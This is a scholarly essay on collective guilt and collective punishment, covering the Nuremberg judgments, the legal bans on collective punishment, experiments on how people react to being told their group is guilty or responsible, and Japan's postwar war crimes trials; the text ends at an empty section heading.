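Another possible repair is to call people guilty only if a fair procedure has found them so. The judges of the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried the leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, had to think hard about such procedures because the tribunal's charter allowed them to declare a whole organisation criminal. Other courts could then convict a person of membership and sentence him to death.

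In their judgment, which the Mazal Library reproduces, the judges called this procedure "far reaching and novel" and warned that it could produce great injustice. They named as a leading principle "that criminal guilt is personal, and that mass punishments should be avoided". They still accepted that a group could be criminal, but it had to be bound together and organised for a common purpose, and its members had to have formed or used it in connection with the crimes in the charter. Membership alone was not enough to bring a person under a declaration, which was to leave out members who had not known of the criminal aims or acts, and members whom the state had drafted, unless they had personally taken part in the crimes.

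As Origins' *The Nuremberg Judgment* recounts, the judges then declared the Nazi Party's Leadership Corps, the SS, and the Gestapo together with the Security Service to be criminal, but only for crimes committed after the war began. They declined to do so for the SA storm troopers, the Reich Cabinet, and the General Staff and High Command.

A later tribunal at Nuremberg tried private German citizens before judges chosen by the American war department. The judges admitted that people might doubt the trial's fairness. They committed themselves to familiar principles of English and American law, beginning with the rule that no one can be convicted without proof of personal guilt beyond a reasonable doubt (the Mazal Library also reproduces this passage).

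These are excellent rules about when a state may punish somebody. They do not define guilt, because nobody can prove a person guilty at a trial unless he was guilty before it started. Under a definition based on fair procedure, Hitler was never guilty of the murder of the Jews, since he killed himself before any court could try him. Dora would be guilty if her trial was fair and the forgery deceived a careful court. The rule against calling people guilty without a conviction works better as advice to newspapers, which can ruin people by calling them guilty before a verdict. But it would also prevent historians from saying what everyone knows about Hitler.

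### Guilt whatever follows

The remaining repair is to call a person guilty if he has culpably done wrong, whether or not anyone ever punishes or convicts him. The table applies the New Polis restriction, read as a definition, and the three repairs to the cases so far and to two more keepers. One keeper confesses in return for immunity, and the other once skipped an inspection, with no bad result.

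| Is this person guilty? | If guilty means punished | If it means deserving punishment | If it means convicted by a fair procedure | If it means culpable, whatever follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bram, jailed for neglect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carel, who escaped | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dora, jailed on forged evidence | Yes | No | Yes, if the trial was fair | No |
| Eva, fined with the whole town | Yes | No | No | No |
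| The keeper with immunity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The keeper who skipped one inspection | No | Only if a reproach counts as punishment | No | Yes, of something small |

Whether we define guilt as deserving punishment or as being culpable, we get the same answers except about the smallest faults, and the definitions agree there too if we accept Mill's broad idea of punishment. Culpability seems the better definition because it explains why someone deserves punishment. It also fits the New Polis discussion of Japan, including the remark about people who were not yet born.

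The drawback of calling unpunished people guilty is that no institution decides who is guilty in this sense, so anybody can accuse anybody, which is part of what worried the author. We can reduce this danger by asking for evidence and saying what each person is guilty of. A woman who cheered at a parade in 1937 may be guilty of cheering for something she knew to be cruel, but that does not make her guilty of a massacre.

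### Why the law forbids collective punishment

The fine on every household is a collective punishment. It would also be illegal if an occupying army had imposed it. *Collective punishments*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines the term to include criminal penalties and any other sanction, harassment or administrative measure against a group in retaliation for an act by someone the punishers regard as a member. Occupying powers used such measures to deter attacks by resistance movements. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, now prohibits them against prisoners of war and other protected persons, such as civilians under occupation.

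The Hague Regulations of 1907 contained a weaker version of this rule. They prohibited general penalties on a population for the acts of individuals for which it could not "be regarded as jointly and severally responsible", so an occupier could fine villagers by claiming that they were jointly responsible. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 removed that justification by prohibiting the punishment of protected persons for offences they did not personally commit.

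The ban on collective punishment presupposes that a person can be innocent and still be punished. If punishment made people guilty, villagers could never protest that soldiers had punished innocent people by burning their houses. The ban belongs to the law of armed conflict, however, so it does not apply to a teacher who keeps in a whole class or a captain who cancels a crew's shore leave.

People who propose penalties on whole communities often try to show that the victims are to blame. In *Collective Guilt and Collective Punishment*, Fletcher (2004) examines a plan that the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz published in 2002, during the second Palestinian uprising. Israel would stop all retaliation for five days and then name a village that terrorists had used as a base. After the next attack, its residents would have 24 hours to leave before troops bulldozed the houses. Dershowitz wrote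 that the destruction would be "entirely their own fault", since the Palestinians could have prevented it.

Fletcher notes that this reasoning treats a whole people as one person, although those who lose their houses may not be those who planned the attack. It also ignores the army's role in destroying the village. Dershowitz also argued from complicity. He recalled a rape in a bar where other men cheered the rapists on, and thought it fair to punish the cheering if the penalty was proportionate. The rapist might get twenty years, a man who held the victim down ten, and a man who only cheered one. Fletcher accepts this, but points out that it is ordinary individual justice, with a trial for each man. The plan for the village did not include a trial for each family.

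### Levinson's defence of group sanctions

Some defenders of group penalties do not claim that the people who suffer them are guilty. The American legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2003 that authorities might punish the members of a group simply because they are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control" the people who did wrong. Chapkovski's *Strike one hundred to educate one* describes several ways this could work. Members may police one another to avoid the penalty, and they usually know much more than an outside authority about who is misbehaving. A person tempted to misbehave may also hold back because he does not want his friends to suffer.

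An example shows why it can be tempting to threaten a whole town with fines for one person's neglect. Suppose a dike keeper saves 100 euros by neglecting his stretch, and the ministry's inspector catches one such keeper in ten. A fine then has to exceed 1,000 euros to make neglect unprofitable on average, and he may not have the money. The townspeople walk along the dike every day and would catch six in ten, so if they reported him, any fine above 167 euros would be enough. But watching and reporting are unpleasant, and a threat to fine every household gives them a reason to do it.

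Legislators in medieval England used collective punishment. Under the Statute of Winchester of 1285, a whole district had to answer for robberies committed in it. Liptak, in *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?*, gives recent examples, such as a grandmother evicted from public housing because her grandson sold drugs there. The Pakistani Army told tribal elders to hand over 72 men wanted for sheltering members of Al Qaeda, or soldiers would demolish houses in their town. People in the past may have accepted such methods without believing in inherited or collective guilt. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, argues that the Athenians mostly thought of them as a deterrent and used them fairly rarely.

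Levinson's defence is awkward for the New Polis author. The official who fines Eva's household openly says that he is not accusing her of anything, but under the restriction we would call her guilty. Both writers want to change how group members behave, the author by calling the group responsible and Levinson by fining it. Neither seems to offer any protection for people who have done their part.

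Levinson also told Liptak that he did not find it so obvious that the people who bear such penalties are truly innocent, since they may have failed to stop or report a crime. This is a different defence, because it makes the penalty a response to each person's own negligence. By that reasoning Eva should pay nothing, and the ministry would have to find out who had been negligent, which a group fine was supposed to make unnecessary. The article *The Myth of Innocence* goes further and defends both holding whole groups guilty and punishing them. It argues that sanctions against an entire people may be effective if they live in an open and democratic state, and gives the Israelis as the best current example.

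Whether group penalties work is a factual question, and there is little good evidence. *Strike one hundred to educate one* reports a public goods game at Columbia University with 108 people in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, a player had 20 tokens and was supposed to contribute at least 11. A computer checked each group one time in three. In some groups it fined each player who had given too little 7 tokens, and in others it fined all three if any of them had given too little. In half the conditions, players could also pay to punish one another.

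Without punishment among players, group and individual fines produced almost the same contributions, about 8 tokens on average. With it, players gave 10.0 tokens under group fines and 11.4 under individual ones, the opposite of what we would expect from Levinson's argument. But there were only nine groups in one condition and ten in the other, so a few uncooperative groups could have caused the difference. The fine was also too small to deter a selfish player, who would lose 5.5 tokens by raising a contribution from nothing to 11 but faced an expected fine of only 2.3. The computer could see every contribution at no cost, so it gained nothing from the players' knowledge of one another. Chapkovski acknowledges this last limitation.

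An experiment on climate policy supports the same conclusion. When organisers penalised three people because one of them had contributed nothing, the two who had paid their fair share of 2 euros gave about 1.97 afterwards, compared with 2.37 among similar players in another version of the game. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* reports that the free riders gave more, but the fair players gave less, which cancelled out the gain. So group penalties may discourage the people whose cooperation they depend on.

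Dillbary and Miceli treat the size of the punished group as something the authorities choose, so punishing innocent people is often deliberate. They aim to explain the logic of the practice without recommending it, and they find that the authorities often act out of self-interest and bigotry. That is a strong practical reason to distrust an official who says he is fining a whole community only as a deterrent.

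### Two kinds of guilt in Genesis

Fletcher believes in collective guilt, as his lectures on guilty nations showed, but he rejects collective punishment. "It doesn't follow from collective guilt that you can impose collective punishment," he told Liptak. He supports this with a close reading of Genesis, where he finds two ideas of guilt, only one of which requires punishment.

The Hebrew word for guilt, *asham*, first appears in a story that Genesis tells three times. Abraham, and later his son Isaac, enters a foreign country, fears that the local men will kill him to get his wife, and says that she is his sister. In the version about Isaac, King Abimelech discovers the lie and protests that one of his people might have slept with her, "and you would have brought guilt upon us". That man would not have known that she was married, and the rest of the people would have done nothing. In the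 first version, plagues strike Pharaoh's whole household. Fletcher calls this guilt as pollution. It comes from the act itself, whatever anyone knew or intended, and it stains everyone equally.

If guilt is a stain, it has to be removed. In Leviticus, the guilt and the sacrifice that removes it have the same name, *asham*. Fletcher thinks people still hold a version of this idea when they believe that a crime damages the moral order and that punishment restores it.

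The other idea appears in the story of Joseph. His ten older brothers throw him into a pit, and he ends up a slave in Egypt. Years later, during a famine, they go to Egypt for food. Joseph, now governor, recognises them, but they do not recognise him. He accuses them of spying, locks them up for three days and then demands that one of them stay behind while the others fetch their youngest brother, Benjamin. They then say to one another that they are guilty, because they saw Joseph's anguish when he pleaded with them and did not listen.

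Fletcher takes this guilt to be the recognition of having done wrong. The brothers had always known what they did, but they only now see, as a group, what it meant. He thinks their confession makes punishment unnecessary and prepares for the reconciliation a few chapters later.

The story of Joseph and his brothers supports Fletcher less firmly than he suggests. Right after confessing, the brothers say their guilt is why distress has come upon them, which sounds as if they think they are being punished. Fletcher notices this and prefers what he considers a deeper reading, in which the confession does more than explain their bad luck. But Joseph has their brother Simeon tied up in front of them in the same verse in which he weeps. The story at least shows that people can recognise their guilt before anybody sentences them for the crime they confess.

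Fletcher's distinction also clarifies the New Polis argument. If guilt is a stain, the matter is closed once the stain is gone, which is the finality the article attributes to the word. Because such a stain spreads to people who did nothing, they understandably recoil from collective guilt. Neither point holds if guilt is the recognition of having done wrong. Confessing does not end the matter for Joseph's brothers, and nobody uninvolved is accused.

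Fletcher mentions South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission as a way to confess without being obliged to suffer punishment. The Commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid. Under the New Polis restriction, a policeman who admitted to torture there and received amnesty would not be guilty, even though the hearing was held so that he would say publicly what he had done.

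Fletcher imagines Jews and Palestinians each confessing the wrongs they have done to the other, as a step towards peace. He admits that this is a fantasy, because neither side would trust the other not to treat a confession as a licence for military punishment. If he is right, the belief that guilt leads to punishment makes people less willing to admit wrongdoing. Like the New Polis author's own argument, this one is about which ways of speaking are useful, and it counts against tying the word "guilty" to punishment. The author could answer that both sides might say "we are responsible" instead. But in the post's forward-looking sense, that would be a promise to do better, and each side may first want the other to admit what it did.

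## How people react when their group is called guilty or responsible

The New Polis author's case for not calling whole groups "guilty" depends on the claims that people recoil when somebody calls their group guilty and become more willing to change their behavior when somebody calls it responsible. An experimenter could test both claims by telling some people that their nation is guilty of a harm, others that it is responsible for the harm, and the rest neither, then comparing what they do. Psychologists have mostly tested parts of this comparison separately.

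Many of the people in these studies may have felt guilty, but they could not have been guilty of the harm because it happened before they were born. Their answers are evidence of how people react to an accusation, but not of whether it is true.

### Who feels guilty for the group

Much of the modern research goes back to *Guilty by association* (1998), by the psychologist Bertjan Doosje and colleagues. In a laboratory experiment, they showed that people can feel guilty about what their group has done, and that this differs from guilt about their own conduct. They then ran a field experiment on how Dutch people react to their country's colonisation of Indonesia. When the researchers drew attention to both the good and the bad in that history, people who identified weakly with their nation felt more guilt than those who identified strongly. Support for compensating the victims followed much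 the same pattern.

The people who identified most felt the least guilt, which is awkward for philosophers who think that a member who identifies with the group can fittingly feel guilt for what "we" did. Perhaps strong identifiers had more to lose by admitting the bad things the group had done, and the good things let them avoid doing so.

In *The Illogic of Collective Guilt*, the American economist Bryan Caplan reports polls on collective guilt that he ran on Twitter in August 2020. He had expected 70 or 80 per cent to answer that people are never collectively guilty, and was surprised by how few did. Respondents accepted guilt for the actions of one's nation about as readily as collective guilt in general. They were slightly more sceptical about families and moderately more so about religions. Almost nobody accepted guilt for one's ethnic group, and even fewer accepted it for one's gender.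 Caplan finds it puzzling that respondents accepted guilt for nations more readily than for families, since people have far more influence over their families.

He does not consider one possible explanation, that respondents were thinking about whether a group can make decisions together. The order runs roughly from groups that can to groups that cannot. A nation has a government and a family can talk things over, but nobody can decide for all men. If this is the explanation, the respondents' view was close to that of philosophers who hold that only organised groups can be blameworthy.

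However, the polls are too weak to support this or any other theory. The respondents were people who followed one outspoken economist and chose to answer. Anyone could answer one poll and skip the next, so the differences may partly reflect who voted in each. Caplan also didn't explain what he meant by "guilty", so some respondents may have been thinking of blame and others of who should pay.

### Do people turn against the victims?

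The Israeli psychoanalyst Zvi Rex is said to have remarked bitterly that the Germans will never forgive the Jews for Auschwitz. The theory behind the remark goes back to the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who argued in 1955 that people ward off partly repressed guilt by finding fault with those their group has wronged. If he was right, talk of collective guilt could harm the victims.

Roland Imhoff and Rainer Banse tested the theory in *Ongoing Victim Suffering Increases Prejudice* (2009). They gave 63 German psychology students an account of Auschwitz. One version ended by describing how Jews still suffered from its consequences, and the other said that this history had no direct implications for Jews today. The experimenters also attached some students to a machine that they claimed could detect untruthful answers. Without the machine, reading about continuing suffering made students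 express less prejudice against Jews, allowing for what they had said three months earlier. With the machine, it made them express more. This suggested that the reminder increased prejudice and that students normally hid it out of politeness. The effect was fairly large (f = 0.36, where 0.25 counts as medium and 0.4 as large).

Imhoff and Banse's result rested on very few people. They excluded 15 students who misremembered whether the text had mentioned continuing suffering, and 13 of those students had read the version that mentioned it. That probably left nine or ten students in each of the two most important groups.

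Imhoff then won a grant to study why the effect occurred, but could not reproduce it. *In Search of Experimental Evidence for Secondary Antisemitism* (Imhoff and Messer, 2019) describes eight further studies with a total of 817 participants. The table gives the effect in each as Hedges's g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means more hostility or less warmth, as Adorno's theory predicts.

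| What participants did | Participants | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Read about Auschwitz and its consequences, some with a supposed lie detector | 83 | 0.13 |
| Read about Nazi or Japanese atrocities, some with a supposed lie detector | 96 | −0.08 |
| Reconstructed from memory the face of a man after a text that did or did not mention the Holocaust (three studies) | 61, 94 and 89 | 0.54, 0.17 and −0.60 |
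| Rated criticisms of Israel, with or without a reminder of the Holocaust (two studies of passers-by in Cologne) | 100 and 196 | −0.06 and 0.02 |
| Watched a report of rocket attacks on an Israeli village, with or without a reminder | 98 | −0.31 |

The average is almost exactly zero. The one sizeable result in the predicted direction, 0.54, is not evidence of hostility to Jews, because mentioning the Holocaust also made people remember a Christian man's face as colder, by about the same amount. Imhoff and Messer admit that all their studies were small and that none repeated the original exactly. They think the 2009 finding may well have been a fluke, though they say German attitudes may have changed since 2007.

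The larger of the Cologne studies comes closest to testing an accusation against a whole people. Some passers-by read a reminder stressing that most Germans, from every part of society, had taken part in the genocide or wilfully ignored it. They were no more critical of Israel than those who had not read it, although the study took place during the Gaza war of 2014, when criticism would have come easily. With 196 people, the study could have missed a small backlash but probably not a medium one.

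Psychologists had also reported that people who feel collectively responsible for a harm come to see its victims as less than fully human. In earlier experiments, participants whose group was to blame thought the victims less prone to emotions considered uniquely human, such as hope and shame. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this in three studies whose hypotheses and methods they had registered in advance, reported in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* In each of the first two, 252 British residents read about people in Lagos harmed by climate change or about workers in the fast-fashion industry. Some texts blamed the British public, and others blamed oil companies or the heads of fashion firms.

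The British readers who were told that Britain was responsible did not dehumanise the people of Lagos. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated them at 53.9 for positive, uniquely human emotions, compared with 50.7 among those who read that oil companies were responsible. The difference is small enough to be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A third study, which used 64 emotions instead of 16, did not support the theory either.

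Some people do react badly, though, and attachment to the group seems to matter. In July 2024, 4,408 adults in Spain took part in a survey experiment on antisemitism. Two groups read a short text about the persecution of Jews, and one group's text also mentioned Spain's expulsion of its Jews in the fifteenth century. Mentioning the expulsion raised average agreement with antisemitic statements by less than a twentieth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. But agreement fell by about half a point among the 14 per cent who felt least Spanish and rose by a fifth of a point among the 57 per cent who felt most Spanish. That rise could be due to chance. The difference between weakly and strongly attached people is better established, and it agrees with what Doosje and colleagues found about guilt.

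Kurdi, Krosch and Ferguson ran seven preregistered studies with 5,323 online volunteers for *Oppressed Groups Engender Implicit Positivity*. Reading about a group's oppression made people's automatic associations with that group more positive, except in an experiment that used a text about slavery in the United States.

The New Polis author, however, said only that people recoil from the accusation, not that they turn against victims. This narrower claim has better support. According to *From Threat to Challenge*, a review of research on historical trauma, people "more often than not" react defensively to reminders of harm their group did. They blame outside causes, distance themselves from the wrongdoers, justify what happened or resist efforts to put it right. This is the reviewers' judgement of a mixed literature, not a measured rate. They also describe people who respond by trying to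 do better.

The accuser's identity may matter too. Jaspers noticed that Germans in 1945 wanted to know who had put up the posters calling them guilty. In *The threat of those who "understand"*, Zebel, Doosje and Spears propose that disapproval from the victims should make people feel guiltier, since victims know what happened and have a right to complain, while disapproval from another group with crimes of its own should make them feel less guilty. If so, a government with a bad record is poorly placed to make even a true accusation.

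The claim about resentment has moderate support if it means excuses and denial, particularly among people strongly attached to the group, but very little if it means hostility to the victims.

### What people do when they feel guilty

The New Polis author also suggested that we may want the wartime generation of Japanese to *feel* guilty, so that they would behave differently. Research on the effects of feeling guilty partly supports this.

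*Nuestra Culpa*, by Brown, Gonzalez and colleagues, surveyed non-indigenous Chileans about the Mapuche, the country's largest indigenous group. About 120 people answered twice, eight weeks apart, and a larger sample answered twice, six months apart. In both samples, people who felt more collective guilt at first were more in favour of reparation later. Shame had no such lasting effect. This order makes it less likely that support for reparation produced the guilt. However, the larger sample shrank from 247 people to 137, and people can support reparation in a survey without giving anything up.

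In three experiments reported in *Comparison of the Effects of Individual and Group-Level Perspective Taking*, participants who took the perspective of the wronged group as a whole felt more collective guilt, which partly explained why they were more willing to compensate that group.

Research on guilt in general, most of it personal, suggests that we should expect small effects. Tang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior*, combined 92 samples with 17,248 people and found that making people feel guilty made them slightly more helpful, especially toward the person they had wronged. Wei Peng and colleagues combined 26 studies of messages designed to arouse guilt and also found a small effect (g = 0.19). At that size, a person who saw such a message would score higher than a person who did not about 55 times in 100.

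Peng advises using guilt implicitly, so that people feel they should take on a responsibility, rather than telling them outright that they are responsible for others' suffering (Medical Xpress, 2023). Guilt also worked better for distant issues than for very personal ones. Peng's advice conflicts a little with the New Polis article's recommendation to avoid the word "guilty" but say "responsible" openly.

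The author also claims that naming the guilty lets everyone else off. Petrova (2025), in *Outrage at individual bigotry may undermine support for systemic racial justice*, describes research suggesting that this can happen. When white Americans voiced anger at one particular bigot, they seemed to feel less guilty about racial privilege and so less motivated to support wider change.

The studies by Brennan and colleagues also test, by accident, the claim that naming culprits makes the public feel less responsible. If it did, British people who read that oil companies were to blame should have felt less responsible than people whose text mentioned no harm. They rated their country's responsibility at 44.2 out of 100, compared with 41.4 in the other group. In the fashion study the corresponding scores were 55.9 and 61.6, which is the predicted direction but not a reliable difference. The comparison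 is imperfect, because reading about the harm may have increased people's sense of responsibility while reading about the culprits reduced it.

### Asking for regret instead

Some philosophers think the members of a guilty group should feel something other than guilt. Konzelmann Ziv (2007), in *Collective Guilt Feeling Revisited*, starts from the idea that people who feel guilty believe they must answer for a wrong. A mother may fittingly feel guilty about what her child has done, because they are so closely related. But a worker in a knife factory who feels guilty because a murderer used one of its knives is mistaken about what he must answer for.

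Many members of a group that has done wrong took no part in it, and Konzelmann Ziv argues that it would be unjust to require them to feel guilty. They can regret what happened, and feel sorry for the people it happened to, without accusing themselves. Konzelmann Ziv therefore proposes regret as the minimum we may require of every member. This does not excuse those who did the wrong from feeling guilty as well.

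Only members of a group can regret a massacre as something "we" did and apologise for the group. This answers the objection that regret is too easy because a stranger can feel it too. Konzelmann Ziv disagrees with Gilbert and holds that only individuals have feelings like regret, though they may have them as members of a group.

Psychologists have found that collective guilt and collective regret go with different responses. *Collective regret versus collective guilt* (2012), by Imhoff, Michał Bilewicz and Hans-Peter Erb, reports four studies of reactions to historical atrocities, with 1,249 participants. Guilt was self-focused, followed from a belief that one's side was responsible, and went with an intention to make amends. Regret came from seeing things as the victims did, was less unpleasant, and went more with liking the victims' group and wanting to meet its members. These are associations,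 so a friendly attitude may have produced the regret. *The Role of Perceived In-group Moral Superiority in Reparative Intentions* describes a continuing dispute over whether guilt helps at all, since people may avoid victims whose company makes them feel bad. In its own data, a combined measure of guilt, shame and anger at one's own group predicted willingness to repair the particular harm well.

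If these patterns hold, a government has some reason to hope that citizens feel guilty when it wants them to pay reparations, and to prefer regret when it wants neighbours to live together. Konzelmann Ziv's argument is about what we can fairly ask of people, so it does not depend on either result. Even if innocent citizens who felt guilty gave more generously, it would still be wrong to demand guilt from them.

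Anderson (2008), in *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt*, considers people who feel guilty without having done wrong, including survivors and members of groups that have harmed others. Anderson thinks that guilt about things people could not control may be more than an unpleasant feeling. It may be a sign of something wrong, though not in the person who feels it, and Anderson thinks the best response is sometimes to change a law or an institution together. On this view, a citizen who wrongly thinks she is guilty can still be right that something needs to change.

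### Calling a group responsible

Evidence for the claim about responsibility comes mainly from research on climate change. In *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors*, Obradovich and Guenther (2016) asked people to spend three or four minutes writing a paragraph. One group wrote about how they personally caused climate change, another about how emissions are collectively produced, and a control group about their daily routine. Participants then had a 1% chance of winning $100 and said in advance how much of it they would give to the climate work of the National Audubon Society, an American conservation group.

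The table compares the people who wrote about collective causes with the others. Here d is much the same measure as g, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the writing task had no effect.

| Sample and measure | Compared with the personal group | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,215 people on Audubon's mailing list, pledges | d = 0.12, p = 0.076 | $5.55 more, d = 0.16, p = 0.028 |
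| 304 online workers, pledges | $7 more, d = 0.30, p = 0.036 | $6.60 more, d = 0.28, p = 0.054 |
| 238 of the same workers, pledges about two days later | $6.80 more, d = 0.34, p = 0.031 | – |
| 451 other online workers, intention to cut their own emissions | d = 0.26, p = 0.022 | – |

Writing about one's personal part made no reliable difference to pledges or intentions. Every comparison in the table favours the collective message, and the result is stronger when Obradovich and Guenther pool the first two samples. But the effects are small, and the p-values are close to 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. A study with only about a hundred people in each group would detect a true effect of 0.3 little more than half the time. The pledges also cost participants little. Each had a one in a hundred chance of winning, so promising an extra $7 cost seven cents on average.

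*How to talk about climate change so people will act* (2016) reports that Obradovich said the effects on each person were small, though they could add up to millions of dollars across all donors. He also wanted to know whether the message would work on people who were not already convinced. About 85 per cent of the online workers and 94 per cent of the Audubon group believed that the climate was changing.

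Another difficulty is that the collective message did not call anybody responsible. It mentioned cars, aeroplanes and heating, and asked where emissions come from, without saying "we". The personal message, which asked "In what ways do you cause climate change?", was much closer to an accusation. The experiment therefore shows that people gave a little more when they thought about a shared cause than when they thought about their own part in it. It is weaker evidence that people respond to hearing that their group is responsible. In the sample of 451, the participants who wrote about collective causes reported more fear and anxiety than the others but felt no guiltier, so guilt probably does not explain why they gave more.

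Brennan and colleagues told people that their group was responsible, and this raised how responsible people thought it was. Those who read that British residents had contributed to the harm in Lagos rated their country's responsibility at 63.2 out of 100, against 44.2 for those who read about the oil companies, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the fashion study the gap was about half a standard deviation. This is good evidence for the step in the New Polis argument that calling a group responsible can spread the belief that it is. Participants then rated other people's emotions, so the fashion study cannot show whether any of them bought fewer clothes.

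The weakest step is therefore from believing to changing. It also matters that these participants read their texts alone at a screen, because a private message gives people no reason to expect others to change too.

Taking part in a shared project may make people readier to act, even if nobody tells them that they are guilty or responsible. *Participating in a Digital-History Project Mobilizes People for Symbolic Justice* (Ditlmann et al., 2025) reports experiments with 552 students and 900 online workers in Germany. Participants helped to digitise records of people persecuted by the Nazis, as part of an archive project open to the public. This made them readier to act for symbolic justice and for better relations between groups today, and the effect was still there two weeks later. Ditlmann and colleagues measured collective guilt as one possible reason, but expected the main one to be people's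 belief that their own contribution counted. They also thought that seeing so many others take part might make remembering seem normal in Germany.

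## Japan and the war that ended in 1945

*Some initial thoughts on collective failure, responsibility, and guilt* tests its vocabulary on the case of Japan. It supposes that the atrocities committed by Japan's army and occupying authorities between 1932 and 1946 came from the Japanese people's collective failure to curb their society's militarism. The post discusses the case in a few paragraphs and gives no figures.

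Tanaka (2006) recounts in *Crime and Responsibility* that the Japanese army set off an explosion on a railway in southern Manchuria on 18 September 1931 and used it as a pretext for seizing the region. Full-scale war with China began in July 1937 and war with the United States and Britain in December 1941. Japan surrendered in August 1945.

### Whose losses count

The war killed about 3 million Japanese (*Why Ishiba shouldn't issue a WWII 80th anniversary statement*, The Japan Times, 2025). According to Tanaka, a third of the men born between 1920 and 1922 had died by the time it ended. In September 1945 the prime minister, Prince Naruhiko Higashikuni, told parliament that fire had destroyed 2.2 million houses and that nearly ten million people had suffered because of the war.

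The peoples Japan attacked lost far more lives. Tanaka puts serious estimates of war-related deaths in China at between 10 and 20 million, and the introduction to *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* gives 10 to 30 million, including deaths from the accompanying famine. Even 10 million is more than three times the number of Japanese dead, and it excludes deaths in Korea, the Philippines, Indonesia and elsewhere. Japanese soldiers slaughtered tens of thousands of unarmed Chinese men and boys in Singapore in February 1942 (Dudden 2025, *The Prime Minister's New Old Clothes*).

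Only the 3 million Japanese deaths count towards a collective failure, because the post's definition requires the members of the failing group to be worse off. The war easily meets that condition, but it would do so even if no foreigner had died. A Japanese attack with biological weapons in the Chinese province of Zhejiang went wrong and killed 1,700 Japanese soldiers. Strangely, the definition counts those soldiers but not the Chinese people the attack was meant to kill.

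The condition also makes the failure depend on how the war turned out. By early 1933 the army had taken Manchuria, a territory several times the size of Japan, with little harm to most people at home. If Japan had stopped there and kept the territory, the conquest would probably not meet the definition of collective failure, though it would have been just as wrong.

The post's example therefore combines a ruinous war with the atrocities committed in it, and a people might have to answer for each. In an article of 29 November 1945, translated by the occupation in Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *Press translations* (1945), a writer in the newspaper Yomiuri-Hochi warned that people were confusing responsibility for the war with responsibility for the defeat. When a member of parliament asked who was to blame for the war's failure, the government had promised to learn from its mistakes,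 which sounded to the writer like preparation for the next war. He thought the two inquiries would lead to two different Japans. The definition of collective failure concerns the inquiry into the defeat.

### What ordinary people contributed

Read literally, the definition also requires each member to have done something without which the outcome would not have happened. Almost no Japanese person did, since the army would have invaded China without any particular fisherman's taxes. More than a third of the population was under 15, so "most members" has to mean most adults, and the women among them could not vote until the war was over.

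The looser condition, that most members contributed to the outcome or failed to do what others could reasonably expect of them, fits some years better than others. In the 1920s many newspapers criticised expansion abroad, and the journalist Tanzan Ishibashi argued that Japan should give up its colonies. Around 1931 the papers began to support expansion. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said in *Press Conference by Prime Minister Ishiba* (2025) that war reporting "sold well", circulation rose severalfold, and the news captivated many citizens. Nobody forced people to buy those papers or to cheer. Each reader made it slightly more profitable for papers to praise the army and slightly more dangerous for politicians to restrain it.

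From the autumn of 1937 the government silenced its critics. Akahata's *PM Ishiba in his message on 80th year of war's end* (2025), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, adds that the state had crushed antiwar voices under the Public Order Maintenance Law and kept the public ignorant of what was happening. A woman making shells in 1943 was in much the same position as the peasants under Mao, since nobody could reasonably have expected her to resist. So if most Japanese adults did share in a collective failure, it was mainly in the early 1930s, when support for the army was voluntary. They plausibly did, but no opinion polls from the time show how many of them cheered and how many merely kept quiet.

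### Whom the Allies punished

The Allies held eighty Class A war crimes suspects in Tokyo's Sugamo prison and brought 28 of them to trial, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *The Tokyo War Crimes Trials*. Nineteen were professional soldiers or sailors and nine were civilians. Two died during the trial and the judges found a third mentally unfit, according to the ABA Journal. The judges convicted the other 25. The Allies hanged seven of them, including the wartime prime minister Hideki Tojo, on 23 December 1948.

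Seven Allied powers also held their own trials of lesser offenders in about fifty places across Asia and the Pacific. The figures in the last column come from Cribb and Wilson (2022), *Problems of Justice in the Post-War Allied War Crimes Trials*.

| | Tokyo trial | Trials by seven Allied powers |
|---|---|---|
| Charged or brought to court | 28 | about 5,700 |
| Convicted | 25 | about 4,600 |
| Executed | 7 | about 920 |
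| Sent to prison | 18 (16 for life) | most of the others |
| Still in prison at the end of 1958 | 0 | 0 |

Other counts differ a little. *Japanese War Crimes during World War II* reports that 5,379 people were tried and 4,300 convicted. On any count, fewer than one person was convicted for every 15,000 in Japan's population of a little over 70 million.

The courts could try only enemy subjects, but these included people from Korea and Taiwan, which Japan had colonised. According to the Anzac Portal's *War crimes trials*, one court sentenced Arai Koei to death. He was a Korean who had ill-treated prisoners on the Burma railway, and he may well have deserved to be convicted. But Koreans living in Korea had no vote in Japanese elections, so he could be guilty of his own cruelty without having had any part in a failure of the Japanese people to restrain their army.

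Some convictions are doubtful. An American tribunal found General Tomoyuki Yamashita guilty of what Japanese troops did in Manila in February 1945, though he was more than 200 kilometres away and they had acted without his orders. Courts also convicted camp staff for letting prisoners go hungry late in the war, when there was little food for anyone. Cribb and Wilson say that early judgments tended to be strict about this and later ones took more account of the shortages, though the date of a man's trial surely had no bearing on his guilt.

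The Allied war crimes courts had no jurisdiction over Allied soldiers who killed prisoners. In Makassar in 1946 and 1947, a Dutch tribunal tried dozens of Japanese for war crimes while the Dutch officer Raymond Westerling was carrying out mass executions of Indonesian nationalists nearby. If only those who are punished count as guilty, a victorious army will hardly ever be guilty. Many Japanese made this complaint about "victors' justice".

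### Whom they spared

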